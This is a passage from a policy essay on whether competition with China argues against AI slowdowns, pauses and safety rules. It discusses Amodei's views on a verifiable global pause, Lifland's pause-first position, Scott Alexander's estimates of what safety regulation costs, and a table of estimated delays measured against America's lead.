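Amodei's plan therefore depends on slowing China down. He briefly answered the worry about China in his November essay. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argued that America has other ways to restrain China, has to balance the worry against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this and supports the three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei endorsed. But "reasonable precautions" could mean a few weeks of testing or two years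 of alignment research, and America currently has time only for the first unless it does more to delay China.

The AI Futures Project, whose scenario Gan used to set up the model of three racing labs, thinks safety will take much longer. Writing for the group, Lifland argues that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, and doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If that is right, America could not plausibly build a long enough lead, and the slowdown would need China's agreement.

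### When to pause

In a post on X on December 6, 2026, Amodei opposed a unilateral pause by the American AI industry but said he would support a global one that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He thought the chances of getting a global pause were "very low" but said "we should try". The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reported that he especially doubted anyone could keep such a pause in place for long, and that he required it to be verifiable.

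Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. Philstar (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, but thought a real pause would require several major companies in several countries to stop at the same time, under rules everyone could verify. Amodei seemed to contradict this in his November 30 essay, where he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", but a week later he said a verified global pause would be desirable. So he objects on principle to a pause without China, but objects to one with China only because he doubts it would happen or last.

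He considers a global slowdown more realistic. Yam News' *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代* (2026) lists the tools he named: chip controls, action against distillation, and rapid security improvements at American labs. He also favoured limited agreements with China, such as a crisis hotline and a ban on using AI for the most dangerous military purposes, including biological weapons. Yam News reports that he expected these measures together to gain at least one to two years for safety research. AsiaOne attributes the same gain to a global pause, but Yam News' version better fits what he wrote in September about slowing down.

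Amodei also predicted in the post that China would slow its own development somewhat, because AI threatens the Communist Party. In January he had predicted that if the democracies stopped or slowed, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". The two predictions are hard to reconcile. If the Party has its own reasons to slow down, premise 3 is weaker than he used to suggest, and America can exercise more restraint.

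China's foreign ministry responded on December 8, much as it had in September. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for "genuine multilateralism" and for measures to stop AI "getting out of control", without accepting or rejecting a pause.

Lifland would reverse the order and have America pause first, then negotiate. He and Amodei both want China to accept limits, but they disagree about whether America should stop before China agrees to stop.

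A real pause would be a more convincing signal than a six-week delay, and Chinese state newspapers have dismissed smaller steps as tactics. But a pause could weaken America's bargaining position. If American labs had already stopped, China could gain ground by prolonging the talks. America would need to set a deadline, and for that it would need to know how long its lead was. Recent estimates of China's lag in general ability range from about one month to nine. A three-month pause would leave America comfortably ahead if China was nine months behind, but barely ahead if it was four.

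Pausing first therefore makes the most sense for someone who thinks the danger from AI is high and that China can be persuaded. If China will race whatever happens, pausing first would give up part of the lead for only a few months of safety research, though Lifland would still accept that loss to find out whether a deal was possible.

### What safety rules cost

Most safety rules that American legislators have considered are much milder than a pause. The main bills required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated in 2025 how much such rules would reduce America's lead over China.

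Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do similar work and put the cost of training GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the training cost. People at AI labs told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for rules that campaigners might want next, such as outside audits and ways to verify where chips are.

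With ten times China's compute, America could train a model ten times as large as China's best. If safety rules raised the cost of training by 2 percent, it could still train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. If each of ten rules added 10 percent, they would cut a tenfold advantage to fourfold or fivefold. That would be a serious loss, but smaller than the one he feared from selling China advanced chips, which could cut the advantage to about twofold on the estimates he cites.

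He also thinks some safety rules could help America stay ahead. For example, California's law requires developers to report how they protect their models' parameters, which may make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

Alexander worries more about rules on the use of AI than about rules for a few large developers. Under a law Colorado passed in 2024, for example, schools, hospitals and other organisations that use AI to make decisions about people must assess the systems for discrimination every year. He thinks China hopes to make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster, so rules that discourage adoption could do America more harm.

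His estimate is mostly about money, but the stricter proposals of 2026 would cause delays. A company can pay 2 percent more for a training run without finishing it much later, but spending more wouldn't shorten a legally required 60-day wait before using a new model in research.

### Two other objections to slowing down

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a country can win the AI race either by making the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's September plan threatens both.

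Leavy objects that the plan requires someone to stay in charge of each model and be able to withdraw it, which no developer can do after publishing the model's parameters. He notes that China already leads in open-weight models, and that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. This is a reasonable objection to rules on how companies release models, but it has little to do with how fast the best private models improve, because Anthropic and OpenAI could slow their research without affecting anyone's right to publish a model. Slower progress on American models could even make open-weight development easier to keep up with.

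His worry about superintelligence is the same as the national argument, and it applies only if the slowdown would erase the lead. Donald Trump takes a similar position. The News International reports that he rejected calls for a pause because restrictions would give China an edge.

David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, seems to start from a different aim. He defines victory as a world that runs on American technology. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes him as a strong opponent of AI safety regulation who also tried to dismantle export controls and questioned whether selling AI chips abroad is bad for the United States. Alexander considers this inconsistent, because anyone worried about a 1 percent loss of compute should worry far more about chip sales. But it is consistent with Sacks's definition, under which selling chips abroad can count as winning. That definition gives a safety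 lab no reason to build the most capable model, though, since America could sell more chips than anyone else without having the best AI.

### What recent steps would cost

Anthropic's voluntary steps are small compared with a seven-month lead. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' parameters and improve alignment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would also try waiting 14 days before using that model to improve later ones. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies.

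Lifland estimated how much these steps would delay progress. The table compares his median estimates with a seven-month lead, assuming that China's progress doesn't change.

| Step | What it delays | Median delay | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | About 1% |
| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 7% |
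| 14-day wait throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 13% |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | About 29% |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 50% to 71% |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects add up, especially once models do much of the research themselves.

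These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, which a real law might not require. The lead could also matter more during takeoff, when labs make more progress each month.

According to Lotz, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring the delay against Anthropic's American rivals. A few weeks can drop a company out of first place among them, though Lifland estimates the actual loss would be days. The delay hardly matters compared with China's lag, and it might even protect the lead over China, since Anthropic used some of the time to make its models harder to steal.

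### Where the argument applies

The argument about China gives almost no reason to oppose testing, audits, outside evaluators inside labs or better security. The first three take little compute or time, and better security makes it harder for China to catch up by theft. The argument also gives little reason to oppose withholding a finished model from customers, because research can continue while Chinese labs have less to distill.

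The argument is nearly as weak against restraint by one lab. If Anthropic alone adopted the 14-day wait, or even stopped training altogether, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. Anthropic could lose customers, staff and influence over its rivals, and those rivals might be less careful. These are serious concerns, but they are about competition among American labs.

The argument is stronger against a slowdown by all American labs. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days could use up more than half of the lead before AI automated most office work. That might still be a good use of the lead, particularly since America has several times as much compute as China and could probably regain lost ground. But lawmakers would have to watch the lead closely and be ready to shorten the wait. Tighter chip controls and better security would let them keep the wait in place longer, provided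 the controls didn't provoke China into a much larger effort.

The argument applies most strongly to an American pause with no end date and no agreement with China, because Chinese labs would eventually take the lead unless they stopped too. It applies less clearly to a short pause with a deadline, which risks only part of the lead and might produce an agreement worth far more than a few months of lead.

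Under a global pause that all sides could verify, China would stop too, so the argument would apply only if China cheated. A secret Chinese project would have to close the American lead before it gave China an advantage, which would give inspectors some time to find it. If America's lead were longer when the pause began, inspectors would have more time, so their inspections could be less reliable.
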